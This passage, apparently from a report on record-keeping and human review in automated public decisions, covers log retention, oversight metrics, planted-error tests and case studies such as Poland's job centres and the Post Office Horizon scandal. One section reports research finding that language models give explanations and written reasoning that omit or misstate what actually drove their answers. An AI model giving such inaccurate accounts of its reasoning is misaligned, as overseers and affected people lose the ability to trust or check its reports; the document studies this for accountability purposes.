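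Under a workable rule, the system would keep every question about a case and every tool call until the time for objections and court action is over. It would then delete technical details but keep the items in the first table, and any tool call that changed an entry, for as long as it keeps the notice. If the recipient objects, it would stop deleting. Shi and DiFranzo suggest both this kind of selective preservation and separate views for different readers. The recipient would see the documents used and the changes made, an auditor would also see versions and permissions, and only developers would see the full technical trace.

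This rule still keeps too much about A for some months, and managers may be tempted to look at it. It also fails if someone discovers a mistake after the first period ends. But the items that remain would be enough to show that the model never received page 11.

### Why a model's reason is not evidence of its reasoning

A might try to fill the gap by asking the assistant why it treats 2,200 euros as regular income. The assistant answers that it does so because the register shows the same amount for the past six months, and A copies the answer into the notice.

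The answer contains two claims. The first is about the register, and A can check it by looking at the six months. The second is that these months led the assistant to its figure. A can't confirm this by asking again, because the model writes its explanation the same way it wrote the summary, by producing text that fits the text before it. This process doesn't guarantee that the explanation matches the earlier calculation.

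In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used simple addition to demonstrate the problem. They traced the internal steps by which one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer was the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. Both the sum and the method were correct, but the model had not used that method.

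Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that pointed to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so an accurate account would mention the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

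These percentages can't be applied to an office's current assistant, because both models date from early 2025 and exam questions with planted hints differ from benefit files. But the results show that a model's written reasoning can leave out the factor that decided its answer. In a benefits office, that factor might be the order of the documents or a nationality mentioned in the file.

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) raises the same concern about public decisions. Caputo warns that a system that refuses a benefit might cite factors that did not affect the decision or evidence that isn't in the record, and that courts might believe the explanation. Caputo adds that officials' explanations can have the same weakness, and that invented statements by AI have become less common.

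That comparison is fair, but an official's reason and an assistant's reason still differ. If official A writes "regular, because the register shows the same amount for six months", a superior or a court can question A about it, and A has to defend it. Nobody is accountable for the assistant's sentence until an official has checked the months and adopted the reason. The file should therefore record it as A's reason, note that the software suggested the wording, and list what A checked. The reason then justifies the decision, however the model produced it.

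Someone who needs to know what caused the output has to experiment. The office could copy the case, change the figures for the six months and run the summary 20 times. If all 20 summaries still present 2,200 euros as regular income, the original figures were not necessary for that result. If most no longer do, the explanation becomes more credible. Caputo recommends such tests on similar cases. The office can run them only if it has kept the inputs, the instruction and access to the same model version.

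### The "Fourth Settlement" proposal

Caputo wants US administrative law to require a new kind of record for AI. The paper's title refers to three earlier settlements, long-lasting arrangements that let agencies use expert knowledge while courts and Congress kept some control. The first began with the railway commission of 1887, the second with the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and the third with the later practice of deferring to agencies on complex science. Caputo argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have undone much of these arrangements by moving power away from expert agencies. Meanwhile, federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact.

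At the centre of the proposal is a Model and System Dossier for every AI system that an agency relies on in its decisions. It would cover:

- the system's purpose, and how often officials really depart from its output,
- the data behind it,
- its test results, including attempts to make it fail,
- the plan for monitoring it in use,
- the explanations it can provide, and their known limits,
- every change, with the reason for it,
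- the officials responsible, and
- any restrictions that the supplier imposes.

The dossier would become part of the official record, so people could challenge a decision by pointing to gaps in the dossier. If an update significantly changed the results, the factors behind them or the groups affected, the agency would have to revise the dossier, give notice and explain the likely effect. Caputo calls this the material-model-change trigger. Courts would also practise "deference to audit", presuming that the technical part of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had tested, monitored and documented its system and obtained independent verification.

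In the housing benefit case, a good dossier might show that the office had tested the assistant only on typed documents, or that it knew the assistant had trouble with photographs and used it anyway. It would also name an official responsible for that choice. But the dossier describes the system, and nothing in the list above requires the office to keep the passages retrieved for this recipient. The recipient could therefore learn that the assistant sometimes misses photographed payslips but be unable to prove that it missed theirs.

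Caputo's remedies for invented reasons have a similar gap. The remedies are to have explanations cite specific evidence and to have someone check those citations against the record. This check would expose a payslip that didn't exist, but it would miss the omission in the summary that A used, because the tax register does list 2,200 euros. To find an omission, the checker has to start from the documents and see which ones the summary left out.

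The trigger for model changes can miss effects on small groups. Suppose an update stops the assistant from reading photographs, and this changes the result for 20 of 10,000 recipients. The overall rate of benefit cuts would move by 0.2 percentage points. With a threshold of one percentage point, the agency would treat the update as minor unless it also looked at photographed documents separately.

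When a court defers to an audit, the burden shifts to the recipient of the decision in the same cases. If an audit finds that 99% of summaries contain every decisive document, a court may reasonably trust the system as a whole, but 100 people in every 10,000 still receive a decision based on an incomplete summary. Caputo would let them win by identifying a specific flaw. They could do that with the list of retrieved passages, so the dossier needs to be accompanied by a case record that includes this list.

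The proposal also assumes that agencies can produce reliable documents about their systems. In September 2026, the inspector general who oversees the IRS reported that the agency kept inconsistent records of data checks for high-impact AI, according to Bracken's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). These checks belong in the dossier's section on data, and a court could hardly defer to an audit of them if the agency had recorded them inconsistently.

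## Testing whether the person who signed really decided

Suppose the housing-benefit system recommends an amount in every case, and team leader B has to confirm or reject it. The file names B as the person who decided, even if B confirmed every amount without checking it against the documents. To find out whether B checked, the authority has to test B's work.

UK law treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted criteria for such involvement. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, updated in March 2026, a reviewer should look at the decision while it can still change, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits and take the relevant data into account. The reviewer should do this for every person affected, not just in occasional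 spot checks, because cases that nobody checks have no human involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

The signing rules and personnel records make it easy to establish B's authority and training, but it is much harder to show that B used them.

### What an override rate can show

The override rate is the share of recommendations that an official rejects or changes. It is usually the easiest figure to get because it is in the event log. If B confirmed 996 of 1,000 recommendations last year and rejected 4, the override rate was 0.4%. If the system erred in 5% of cases, it made 50 wrong recommendations. Even if all 4 rejections were justified, B still confirmed 46 wrong recommendations.

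But the same 4 rejections could also be the work of a careful official:

| System's error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | Most that B can have caught | Errors that passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4 | 4 (100%) | 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 (40%) | 6 |
| 5% | 50 | 4 (8%) | 46 |
| 20% | 200 | 4 (2%) | 196 |

In the first row, B may have caught every mistake, in which case a manager who demanded more rejections would be asking B to overturn correct decisions. When the tool is accurate, a low override rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the reviewer really decided.

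The authority has to find the error rate another way. It could draw 200 of the 996 confirmed cases at random and have experienced caseworkers decide them again from the original documents, without seeing the recommendation or B's decision. If they find 9 wrong amounts, the error rate in the sample is 4.5%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 2.4% and 8.3%, so B probably confirmed between 24 and 83 wrong amounts. Even 24 is six times the number of recommendations B rejected. The method works less well where the law leaves room for judgement, because two careful officials may disagree without either being wrong.

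A high override rate doesn't prove good work either. If B rejected 100 of the 1,000 recommendations at random, B would on average catch 5 of the 50 errors and overturn 95 correct recommendations. The override rate would be 10%, but the decisions would be worse than if B had confirmed everything.

An overall rate can also hide a group of cases that nobody examined. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. The benefits office should therefore calculate separate rates for increases and cuts.

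According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), a law firm's account of the regulator's position, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

### Time, documents and reasons

Logs of approval times and opened documents are better evidence that a signer didn't examine a case than that they did. If B confirmed 700 cases without opening any source document, according to the logs, B can't have checked those figures against the sources unless B saw the documents elsewhere, such as on a printout.

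Approval times need a benchmark. The authority can time a few officials while they check typical cases properly. If they all need at least two minutes and B's median approval time is 15 seconds, B is probably not checking.

A fairer test compares how long B spends on different cases. An official who examines cases will normally take longer when a payslip contradicts the tax register than when the two agree. If B spends 40 seconds on each kind of case, B has probably not noticed the contradictions. This test works for both fast and slow readers, but someone first has to identify quite a few contradictory cases.

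Written reasons are good evidence that the official really decided if they contain something the official couldn't have copied from the recommendation. "February payslip, page 11, shows a one-off bonus" is such a reason if the recommendation never mentioned the payslip. An auditor can count how many of the official's reasons mention a fact that is in the documents but not in the recommendation. Identical wording across cases is weaker evidence that the official didn't decide, because 300 similar cases may deserve the same reason. If an AI assistant can read the documents and draft reasons, even a specific detail doesn't show that the official found it.

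### Test cases with known errors

The most direct test is to give B cases that contain known errors. The authority copies closed cases, adds an error to each, such as counting a bonus as regular pay, and mixes the copies into B's queue. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, lists a similar option called "mystery shopping", in which reviewers get deliberately misleading information.

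Suppose the authority plants 40 errors and B catches 10. The detection rate is 25%, but with so few cases B may have been lucky or unlucky. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, gives a range of true detection rates that are compatible with the result. If the official catches k of n errors, the limits of the interval are

(k + z²/2 ± z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²),

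where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With k = 10 and n = 40, this becomes

(11.92 ± 5.70) / 43.84,

or about 14% to 40%. B therefore probably misses at least 60% of such errors. With 400 planted errors and 100 caught, the interval would shrink to about 21% to 29%, but few officials could work through 400 test cases on top of their normal load.

The test also needs copies without errors, because an official who rejected everything would catch all 40. The authority therefore also has to count how many correct recommendations the official rejects. If B rejects 25% of the wrong ones and 24% of the correct ones, B is hardly distinguishing between them.

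The detection rate can be used to check the other figures. If B catches a quarter of all errors and the system made 50, B would have rejected about 12 recommendations last year, not 4. At that rate, four justified rejections correspond to about 16 errors, so the system may be more accurate than the authority thought. Alternatively, the planted errors may have been easier to spot than real ones, or B may have heard about the test and read more carefully. Chance could also explain part of the gap, because if the true detection rate were 14%, one would expect only 7 rejections.

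The result applies only to errors of the kind the authority planted. An official who spots every wrong sum may still miss a payslip that an AI summary left out. The authority must stop each test case before a notice goes out. It should tell staff in general terms that it runs such tests, since secret tests of named employees can damage trust and may break employment rules.

For decisions without a single right answer, the authority can vary the recommendation and keep the case the same. Suppose 200 officials each receive the same closed case. For half of them, the system recommends treating the income as regular, and for the other half, as a one-off. If 90 officials in the first group and 15 in the second treat it as regular, the recommendation changed the outcome for about three quarters of them. If the numbers are 55 and 50, most officials evidently decided independently of the recommendation.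 This test shows how strongly the recommendation influences the office as a whole, but not what B did in a particular case.

### What experiments have found

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The opposite tendency, rejecting advice from software even when the software is known to be more accurate than people, is called algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, while having to justify oneself to others reduces it.

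The best-known experiments on public decisions appear in Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In three studies in the Netherlands, participants made an invented decision with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other evidence in the case. Some believed that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first study, with 605 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second study, with 904 participants, confirmed this. It also found selective adherence, meaning that participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

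The 1,345 civil servants in the third study showed no automation bias either, and no selective adherence. The researchers suspect that the childcare benefits affair, then recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If that is right, the result may not hold when no such affair is recent.

These studies compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a person, so their findings are reassuring only about whether officials defer more to the algorithm. The studies would not reveal officials who defer too much to both. If B accepts caseworker A's drafts as uncritically as the system's, B has no automation bias in this sense but still isn't deciding.

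Real officials sometimes notice a tool's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied a hotline for reports of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool gave each report a risk score. A technical fault had caused the tool to show some wrong scores. The staff who screened the calls were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family and the call, which probably helped. An official who sees only the tool's output cannot check it against other information in this way. Because the fault was accidental, nobody was expecting a test, so the study avoids the main weakness of planted errors.

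A more recent study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compares automation bias and algorithm aversion at the US Military Academy at West Point with those in the general public. Neither group was working through a load of housing-benefit cases to a deadline, so a benefits office can't assume the results apply to its own staff.

There is much less evidence on officials who work with language models. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) gives a reason to expect more over-reliance, because these models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible. It also summarises a 2010 review of research from aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people skip independent checks especially when they have a lot to attend to at once. Benefits officials reading a fluent summary on a busy day would plausibly face both risks, but an authority that uses such summaries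 should test this on its own staff.

### Poland's job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get and what they had to do in return. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, the software scored each piece of personal data and each interview answer from 0 to 8 and calculated the profile from the total. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that 2% of people ended up in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, which gave only restricted access to support.

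The law treated the software as an aid, and clerks could change the result. They reportedly did so in fewer than one case in 100. This figure has the same weakness as B's 0.4%, because there is no independent measure of the right profile. But it is more telling alongside other reports, in which clerks mentioned a lack of time, fear of trouble with their superiors and a belief that the calculation was objective, none of which concerns whether the profile suited the person.

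The override rate may also understate the clerks' influence, because they conducted the interview that supplied many of the scores. HIIG reports that the questions appeared open but the answers were fixed, with 22 possible answers to the question about the main obstacle to returning to work. A clerk who had to fit someone's illness and lack of transport into one answer made a judgement before any profile existed. Finding out who decided would require the interviewed person's own words as well as the answer the clerk selected.

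The government abolished the profiling after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal objected to it on procedural grounds related to data protection. The ruling was not based on how rarely clerks changed the result, so it offers little guidance on how much review a human must do.

### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, still appears to use a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It applies rules to immigration records and recommends which action an official should consider next. Staff can accept or reject each recommendation. Rejecting one reportedly required a written reason, while accepting one did not. Under such a design, the record contains officials' reasoning only where they disagreed with the tool. If B's office worked this way, it would have written reasons for only 4 of 1,000 cases.

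The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) summarises the account the Home Office gave in a freedom of information dispute. The Home Office says there are no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. Accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, since staff still have to enter it in another system. The tool does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. Once a year, the Home Office checks a random sample of the data and rules.

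The regulator accepted this description, but the case was about whether the Home Office could keep parts of its documents secret and did not require anyone to measure how carefully staff reviewed recommendations. Having to enter the action as a second step is a safeguard only if the official thinks again at that point. A yearly sample can find faulty rules, but it doesn't test the reviewers unless someone also compares their responses with the correct ones.

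The campaign group Privacy International sees the design very differently, and on 18 August 2025 it complained to the regulator about IPIC and a second tool, which reviews electronic monitoring. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* describes "design nudges" that encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and argues that some decisions may in fact be solely automated. No decision on the complaint appears to be public. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group published on 27 October, still lists IPIC among the tools the government is trialling or using.

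Data could settle much of this dispute, though the acceptance rate alone would not be enough. The Home Office could have independent officials decide a few hundred accepted cases again. It could also give half the staff a version in which accepting and rejecting take the same effort. If that group rejected far more often, the extra work had been discouraging rejections.

### Human review at Homeland Security

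In the United States, the extent of human review can determine which safeguards an AI system needs. An April 2025 policy from the White House budget office sets minimum requirements for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety. The requirements include an impact assessment, staff training and a chance for affected people to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

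The Department of Homeland Security declined to classify several of its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact, although the policy presumed they were. It argued that it did not fully rely on the tools' output and that people reviewed the output before acting. Froude (2026), an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, criticises this justification in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calling it a myth that people can review an AI output without being influenced by it. By the time they see the output, the system has already selected which information to use and which to ignore.

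Froude's main example is a surveillance tower at the border. It detects people, vehicles and animals, assesses whether something is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. The department says the tower "merely alerts" them. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

The general claim goes further than the experiments support. The Allegheny staff could often tell when a score was wrong, and an output can influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. But the argument about the tower is persuasive. An agent can look at the picture after an alert and recognise a cow, but nobody reviews the places for which the tower sends no alert, so human review covers only the system's decisions to send one. The department's test is also stricter than the wording of the policy. An output can be *a* principal basis for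 an action even if the agency doesn't rely on it fully, because an action can have more than one principal basis.

The department could measure the alert's influence by showing agents recorded scenes, some with an alert and some without, and asking where they would send a patrol. If the alert made a large difference to their answers for the same scene, it would be hard to argue that it was a minor consideration. A log of how often agents dismissed alerts would be less informative, for the same reason as B's override rate.

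### Making the approval mean more

An obvious remedy for a design like IPIC's is to require a reason for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting it, so that accepting is no longer easier. If each reason takes one minute, B needs nearly 17 hours to write them for 1,000 cases. The main risk is that B soon pastes "checked and agreed" into every field. The ICO's *Human review* advises logging overrides and their reasons. An authority that follows this advice should also log the reasons for accepting recommendations, or its records will have the same gaps as IPIC's.

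A narrower question is harder to answer by rote. The form could ask B which document confirms the income and what figure it contains. An answer such as "February payslip: 1,700 regular, 500 one-off" takes less than a minute to write and would have exposed the mistake in the housing-benefit case. B could still copy the figure from the recommendation, but an auditor can compare the entry with the document.

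B could also judge the case before the system reveals its recommendation. This gives the strongest evidence that B decided, but it uses up much of the time the tool was meant to save. At 10 minutes a case, 1,000 cases would take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. The office could limit this to a random tenth of the cases, which would take about 17 hours and show how often B and the system agree independently. But if 50 of the 1,000 cases contained errors, only about 5 of those would fall into that tenth, so the sample would be more useful for measuring the problem than for correcting it. It would take less time to have B enter only the disputed fact, here the regular income, before the system shows the amount.

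Some experimental evidence supports making people think first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs with 199 people, including one that required participants to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simply adding an explanation to the suggestion. But the more a design reduced over-reliance, the less participants liked it, and people in offices tend to find ways round steps they dislike.

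Small obstacles can also have side effects. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) tested an extra button that people had to press before they could see a language model's answer to a question. Participants consulted the model less, with little effect on their accuracy, but their behaviour also changed on topics without the button. A benefits office that adds such a step for income questions should therefore check whether officials also stop using the tool where it helps, for instance to find deadlines.

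None of these measures will achieve much if B has 40 notices to approve in ten minutes. The ICO's *Human review* asks organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, sufficient training and enough independence to challenge decisions. If a proper check takes two minutes, B can check at most five notices in ten minutes, so an office that expects 40 makes it impossible for B to check most of them properly.

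## Reconstructing a disputed decision

Tests with planted errors show how carefully team leader B usually works, but not what happened in a particular case. When a recipient disputes a notice, someone has to reconstruct the decision behind it from the traces that remain.

In the original housing-benefit case, caseworker A drafted the notice of 2 March and B approved it. The e-file contains the tax register's report, the draft and the approval, but no note on whether 2,200 euros was the recipient's regular income. The recipient objected on 20 March, writing only that 410 euros seemed too little. The authority rejected the objection in May, and a court will hear the case in September.

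### Eight steps from the notice to the people behind it

An official, lawyer, ombudsman or auditor can follow the same procedure:

1. Fix which decision is in dispute and when the authority made it.
2. Secure the files and logs.
3. Put the events from all systems into one timeline.
4. Match accounts to persons.
5. Recover the rules and data as they stood on the day.
6. Replay the automated steps and re-examine the human ones.
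7. List what nobody can show.
8. Find similar cases and correct them.

An official can export the logs directly, but it should not be A or B. Auditors often have read access. A lawyer has to ask, and will probably have more success requesting specific items, such as the event log for 2 March and the history of the income field, than "the file".

The authority made two decisions, so it matters which one is disputed. B approved the notice in March. A different official rejected the objection in May, when the authority had a second chance to ask for a payslip. This dispute is about version 1 of the notice, approved on 2 March at 10:40.

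Securing the material is urgent. Suppose the office's chat program deletes messages after 180 days, so that messages from 2 March are deleted on 29 August. They still exist if the office suspended deletion when the objection arrived, but not if it waited for the court's letter in September. The investigator should work on copies, record who exported what and when, and ask the tax office and the software supplier to suspend deletion too.

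The systems' clocks may differ. The tax office's log uses universal time, which in March is an hour behind the benefits office's time. Unless the investigator corrects for this, the income query appears to come 59 minutes before A opened the case, as if someone else had made it. The investigator can find such a difference by comparing the times of an event that both systems logged. The query appears at 10:03 in the benefits office's log and at 09:03 in the tax office's.

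The approval log shows only account U0417. The investigator needs the staff list from March, because the office may since have given the number to someone else. The list shows that the account was B's, and the leave calendar shows that B was at work. B is therefore the likely approver, unless a colleague knew the password or an administrator could act under the account.

The benefits system now shows only the corrected income of 1,700 euros. The register's report in the e-file still shows 2,200, and the tax office's history confirms that this was the figure in March. Rerunning the calculation with that figure and the rule version in use at the time again gives 410 euros.

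Nobody can replay the judgement that the income was regular. Instead, a few officials who don't know the outcome can decide the question from the documents available on 2 March. If most of them ask for a payslip, A and B should probably have done so too. If they all accept the figure, the decision was still wrong, but the cause is more likely to be the rule than carelessness. The finished timeline, with invented entries, looks like this:

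| Time | Event | Source | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Rule version 3.2 takes effect and uses the register's figure unchanged | Specification, deployment decision | Officials named there |
| 2 March, 10:02 | Case opened | Benefits system log | A |
| 10:03 | Register query returns 2,200 euros | Logs of both offices, clocks corrected | System, after A opened the case |
| 10:07–10:08 | A asks whether the figure can be right; B tells A to leave it | Chat export | A and B |
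| 10:09 | Income accepted | Benefits system log | A |
| 10:24 | Notice drafted, 410 euros | E-file, version 1 | A |
| 10:40 | Notice approved | E-file log, account U0417 | Probably B |
| 20 March | Objection arrives; deletion suspended | E-file | Recipient; records office |
| 11 May | Objection rejected without a request for a payslip | E-file | Objections officer |
| 12 June | Entry corrected to 1,700 euros plus a bonus of 500 | Tax office history | Tax office |

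Unlike the e-file alone, the timeline shows that A doubted the figure and that B settled the matter before approving the notice.

Nobody opened the register's report from B's account, but B may have seen it on A's screen. A and B may also have spoken on the phone, and nothing shows why A doubted the figure. The investigator should list these gaps and give the reason for each, distinguishing a message that the office deleted from one that never existed.

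The same cause affects other people, because the rule accepts the register's figure for everyone. The office could search for notices since January in which the income was at least 20% higher than the month before. This recipient's income was 29% higher. The search would miss a bonus of 300 euros on top of 1,700, which is an increase of 18% and costs the recipient 90 euros a month. A lower threshold would find more of these cases, but the office would have to request more payslips.

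### What the affected person may see

The recipient could have found the mistake in March with the right material. People generally have a right to inspect their file, but in an automated case it is less clear what the file includes.

An automated system may draw on several databases without producing any documents. In *Rethinking the Notion of the File* (Verfassungsblog, December 2025), the legal scholar Herwig Hofmann therefore proposes that the file list or refer to all information that the system used or that could have had a real impact on the decision, including the data inputs, decision parameters and key datasets. The authority would have to save this information in a form that people can read and open it to the person concerned, courts, complaint boards and ombudsmen.

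Hofmann expects explanations of a system's inner workings to reveal less about individual decisions as systems become more complex. A record of which information the system consulted, kept and discarded would be more useful.

For EU bodies, Hofmann bases this on the Charter's right of access to the file. National authorities must also respect the right to be heard as a general principle when they act within the scope of EU law, and Hofmann cites the Court of Justice's rulings in *Mukarubega* and *Kamino* to support this. A purely national housing benefit would probably fall outside that scope. The proposal also doesn't define "key datasets" or specify who judges whether unused information could have had a real impact.

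*Case 2* (Zußner and Wang, 2026), part of a comparison of legal systems, describes an invented applicant, Ms Tramp, who wants a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program gives a negative opinion, and the authority refuses the licence without further explanation. Matthias Zußner, who analyses Austrian law, considers the refusal unlawful because the reasons are inadequate. Tramp must be able to understand which factors led to the refusal, but the authority could give adequate reasons without revealing the source code. The code does not have to be in the file, and Tramp can see it only if it is there.

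Zußner and Hofmann disagree less than it may seem, because neither asks for source code. The housing-benefit recipient needs the 2,200-euro figure, its source and the formula. The program's code would contain none of the recipient's data. Even if a programmer had typed 33% instead of 30%, the recipient could find the error with a calculator, since the benefit would be 389 euros.

The Austrian position is harder to defend for a trained model, because nobody can check its result with a calculator. A well-written reason may hide a fault that only an expert with access to the system could find. Zußner notes that an Austrian court can request code that isn't in the file through administrative assistance, unless official secrecy protects it. Austria replaced its general duty of official secrecy with a freedom of information law in September 2025, so this exception may have changed.

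Other contributors to *Case 2* describe more open systems. Katrin Nyman-Metcalf expects that in Estonia the code of such a program would probably be online anyway. According to Maximilien Lanna, French law treats the source code of algorithms used for decisions as an administrative document, to which the right of access applies.

Xixin Wang writes that when a company claims a trade secret, a Chinese court must weigh the company's interest against the public interest in disclosure. Wang argues that the factors the AI used and a general account of how it works should never count as secret, because otherwise the authority could decide in a complete black box. Leonardo Parona finds it uncertain whether an AI program is a "document" under the EU institutions' rules on public access. An EU institution that refuses access to a document must explain how disclosure would specifically and actually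 harm a protected interest. This is a sensible test for any authority, because merely citing business secrets would not meet it.

Security can justify withholding some details. If the benefits office tells recipients that it checks every rise in income above 20%, some may report a rise of 19%. The office can withhold the threshold from the recipient and show it to the court, much as the Court of Justice allows for trade secrets. It should still disclose that a check took place and what the result was, and mark every passage it blacks out.

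A file can also be open to inspection but unreadable. According to the 2011 guidance of the Arbeitsgruppe „Elektronische Verwaltungsakte“, people should not have to sue before they can read an electronic file. A German court may demand a complete printout that includes the metadata in understandable form, and an authority can't satisfy the court by pointing to an "original" in its own system. The guidance accepted that this demand might become unreasonable once electronic work was common, and it does not require the authority to create new metadata just for the court.

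### When the record is not good enough

If a German court doubts that an electronic file is complete and unaltered, it may examine the authority's technical and organisational safeguards or have an expert do so. According to the guidance, it may even be obliged to. Many reviewers lack the skills for this. *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2025) lists a lack of expertise, a lack of transparency and gaps in regulation as three obstacles for British courts, tribunals and ombudsmen.

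Suppose the court finds that the record really is deficient. What happens next depends on the country and on what is missing.

A court can annul a decision when parts of the case file are missing. In *Solvay v Commission* (C-109/10 P, 2011), a competition case, the European Commission had lost whole parts of its file, along with the indexes of their contents. Solvay had not been able to inspect the file before the Commission fined it. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the decision because it could not rule out that the lost parts contained something useful for Solvay's defence. Solvay did not have to prove what the missing pages said.

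Remittal sends the case back to the authority for a new decision. Canada's Federal Court did this in the study-permit case *Bista* (2026) because the officer's reasons had gaps. The applicant gets another chance, but the authority may refuse again with better reasons. Zußner explains that in Austria the administrative court must instead decide the merits itself and give its own reasons.

A court can also draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that a missing record would have harmed the party that should have kept it. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an English case about a ship's employee with hearing loss, the employer had failed in its duty to measure noise levels. The Court of Appeal held that a party risks findings of fact against it if it makes evidence impossible to obtain in this way. The defendant was a private employer, but the reasoning would also fit an authority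 that failed to record why it accepted an income figure.

Finally, the outcome may depend on who bears the burden of proof. In China, the authority bears it from the start. Wang describes a 2021 case in which the housing bureau of Yuyao refused a licence to sell bottled gas. The bureau stressed the dangers of explosion and terrorism, but the Zhejiang High Court found that the bureau had submitted no evidence that the applicant failed to meet the legal conditions.

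In German law, the burden of proof depends on the type of decision. An authority that interferes with someone's rights must prove that the conditions for doing so exist, so a gap in its file counts against it. A person who claims a benefit must normally prove the facts that support the claim. But the Arbeitsgruppe „Elektronische Verwaltungsakte“ writes in its guidance that poor record-keeping can shift the burden to the authority in individual cases. This is most likely if the person has proved everything within their control and the faulty file may be why a fact can't be proved. A recipient with a payslip and an upload receipt would be in a good position. The group cites no judgments on this point.

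Nyman-Metcalf reports that in two rulings from December 2022, the Tallinn Administrative Court in Estonia rejected complaints about automated decisions on forestry notifications. The court found that a person had entered the data and that the system only checked whether each notification met the rules, passing problematic ones to an official. The complainants would have won if they had shown a case that the system should have passed on but didn't. Showing this requires a record of what the system checked.

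### US regulations that nobody may be able to defend

In the United States, the 2026 debate about AI and deficient records has focused on rulemaking, the process by which agencies write general regulations. Courts review both regulations and administrative decisions in individual cases on the basis of the record and reasons that existed when the agency acted.

In July, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported concerns that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend while the Trump administration pursues deregulation. In August, former federal officials warned that courts might overturn actions associated with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

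In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026), law professor Bridget Dooling points out that opponents of a regulation would first have to know that the agency had used AI to draft it. Agencies do not acknowledge using AI for specific regulations, and readers often can't detect it from the text. *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) warns that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight if they create no records of their exchanges with AI.

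Missing records can hurt or protect an agency, depending on the error. Suppose an agency has AI summarise 40,000 public comments, and the summary leaves out an important objection. Opponents can compare the comments with the final text and show that the agency never answered the objection, even if they don't know about the AI. But if the AI supplied a plausible reason that no official ever considered, the published text will look normal. Under the presumption of regularity, courts assume that officials did their work properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. Without a record of the AI's part, opponents may never find that evidence.

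### Horizon: entries blamed on the wrong people

British courts made a similar assumption about Horizon, the accounting software of the state-owned Post Office. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches under contract, entered sales and payments in it. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference, and it prosecuted some of them. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes the double edged sword of justice* (2025) reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 based on Horizon evidence.

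In the High Court case *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd (No 6: Horizon Issues)* (2019), 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser ruled on the software on 16 December 2019. The full judgment is among the documents of the Post Office Horizon Inquiry (2026), the public inquiry into the scandal.

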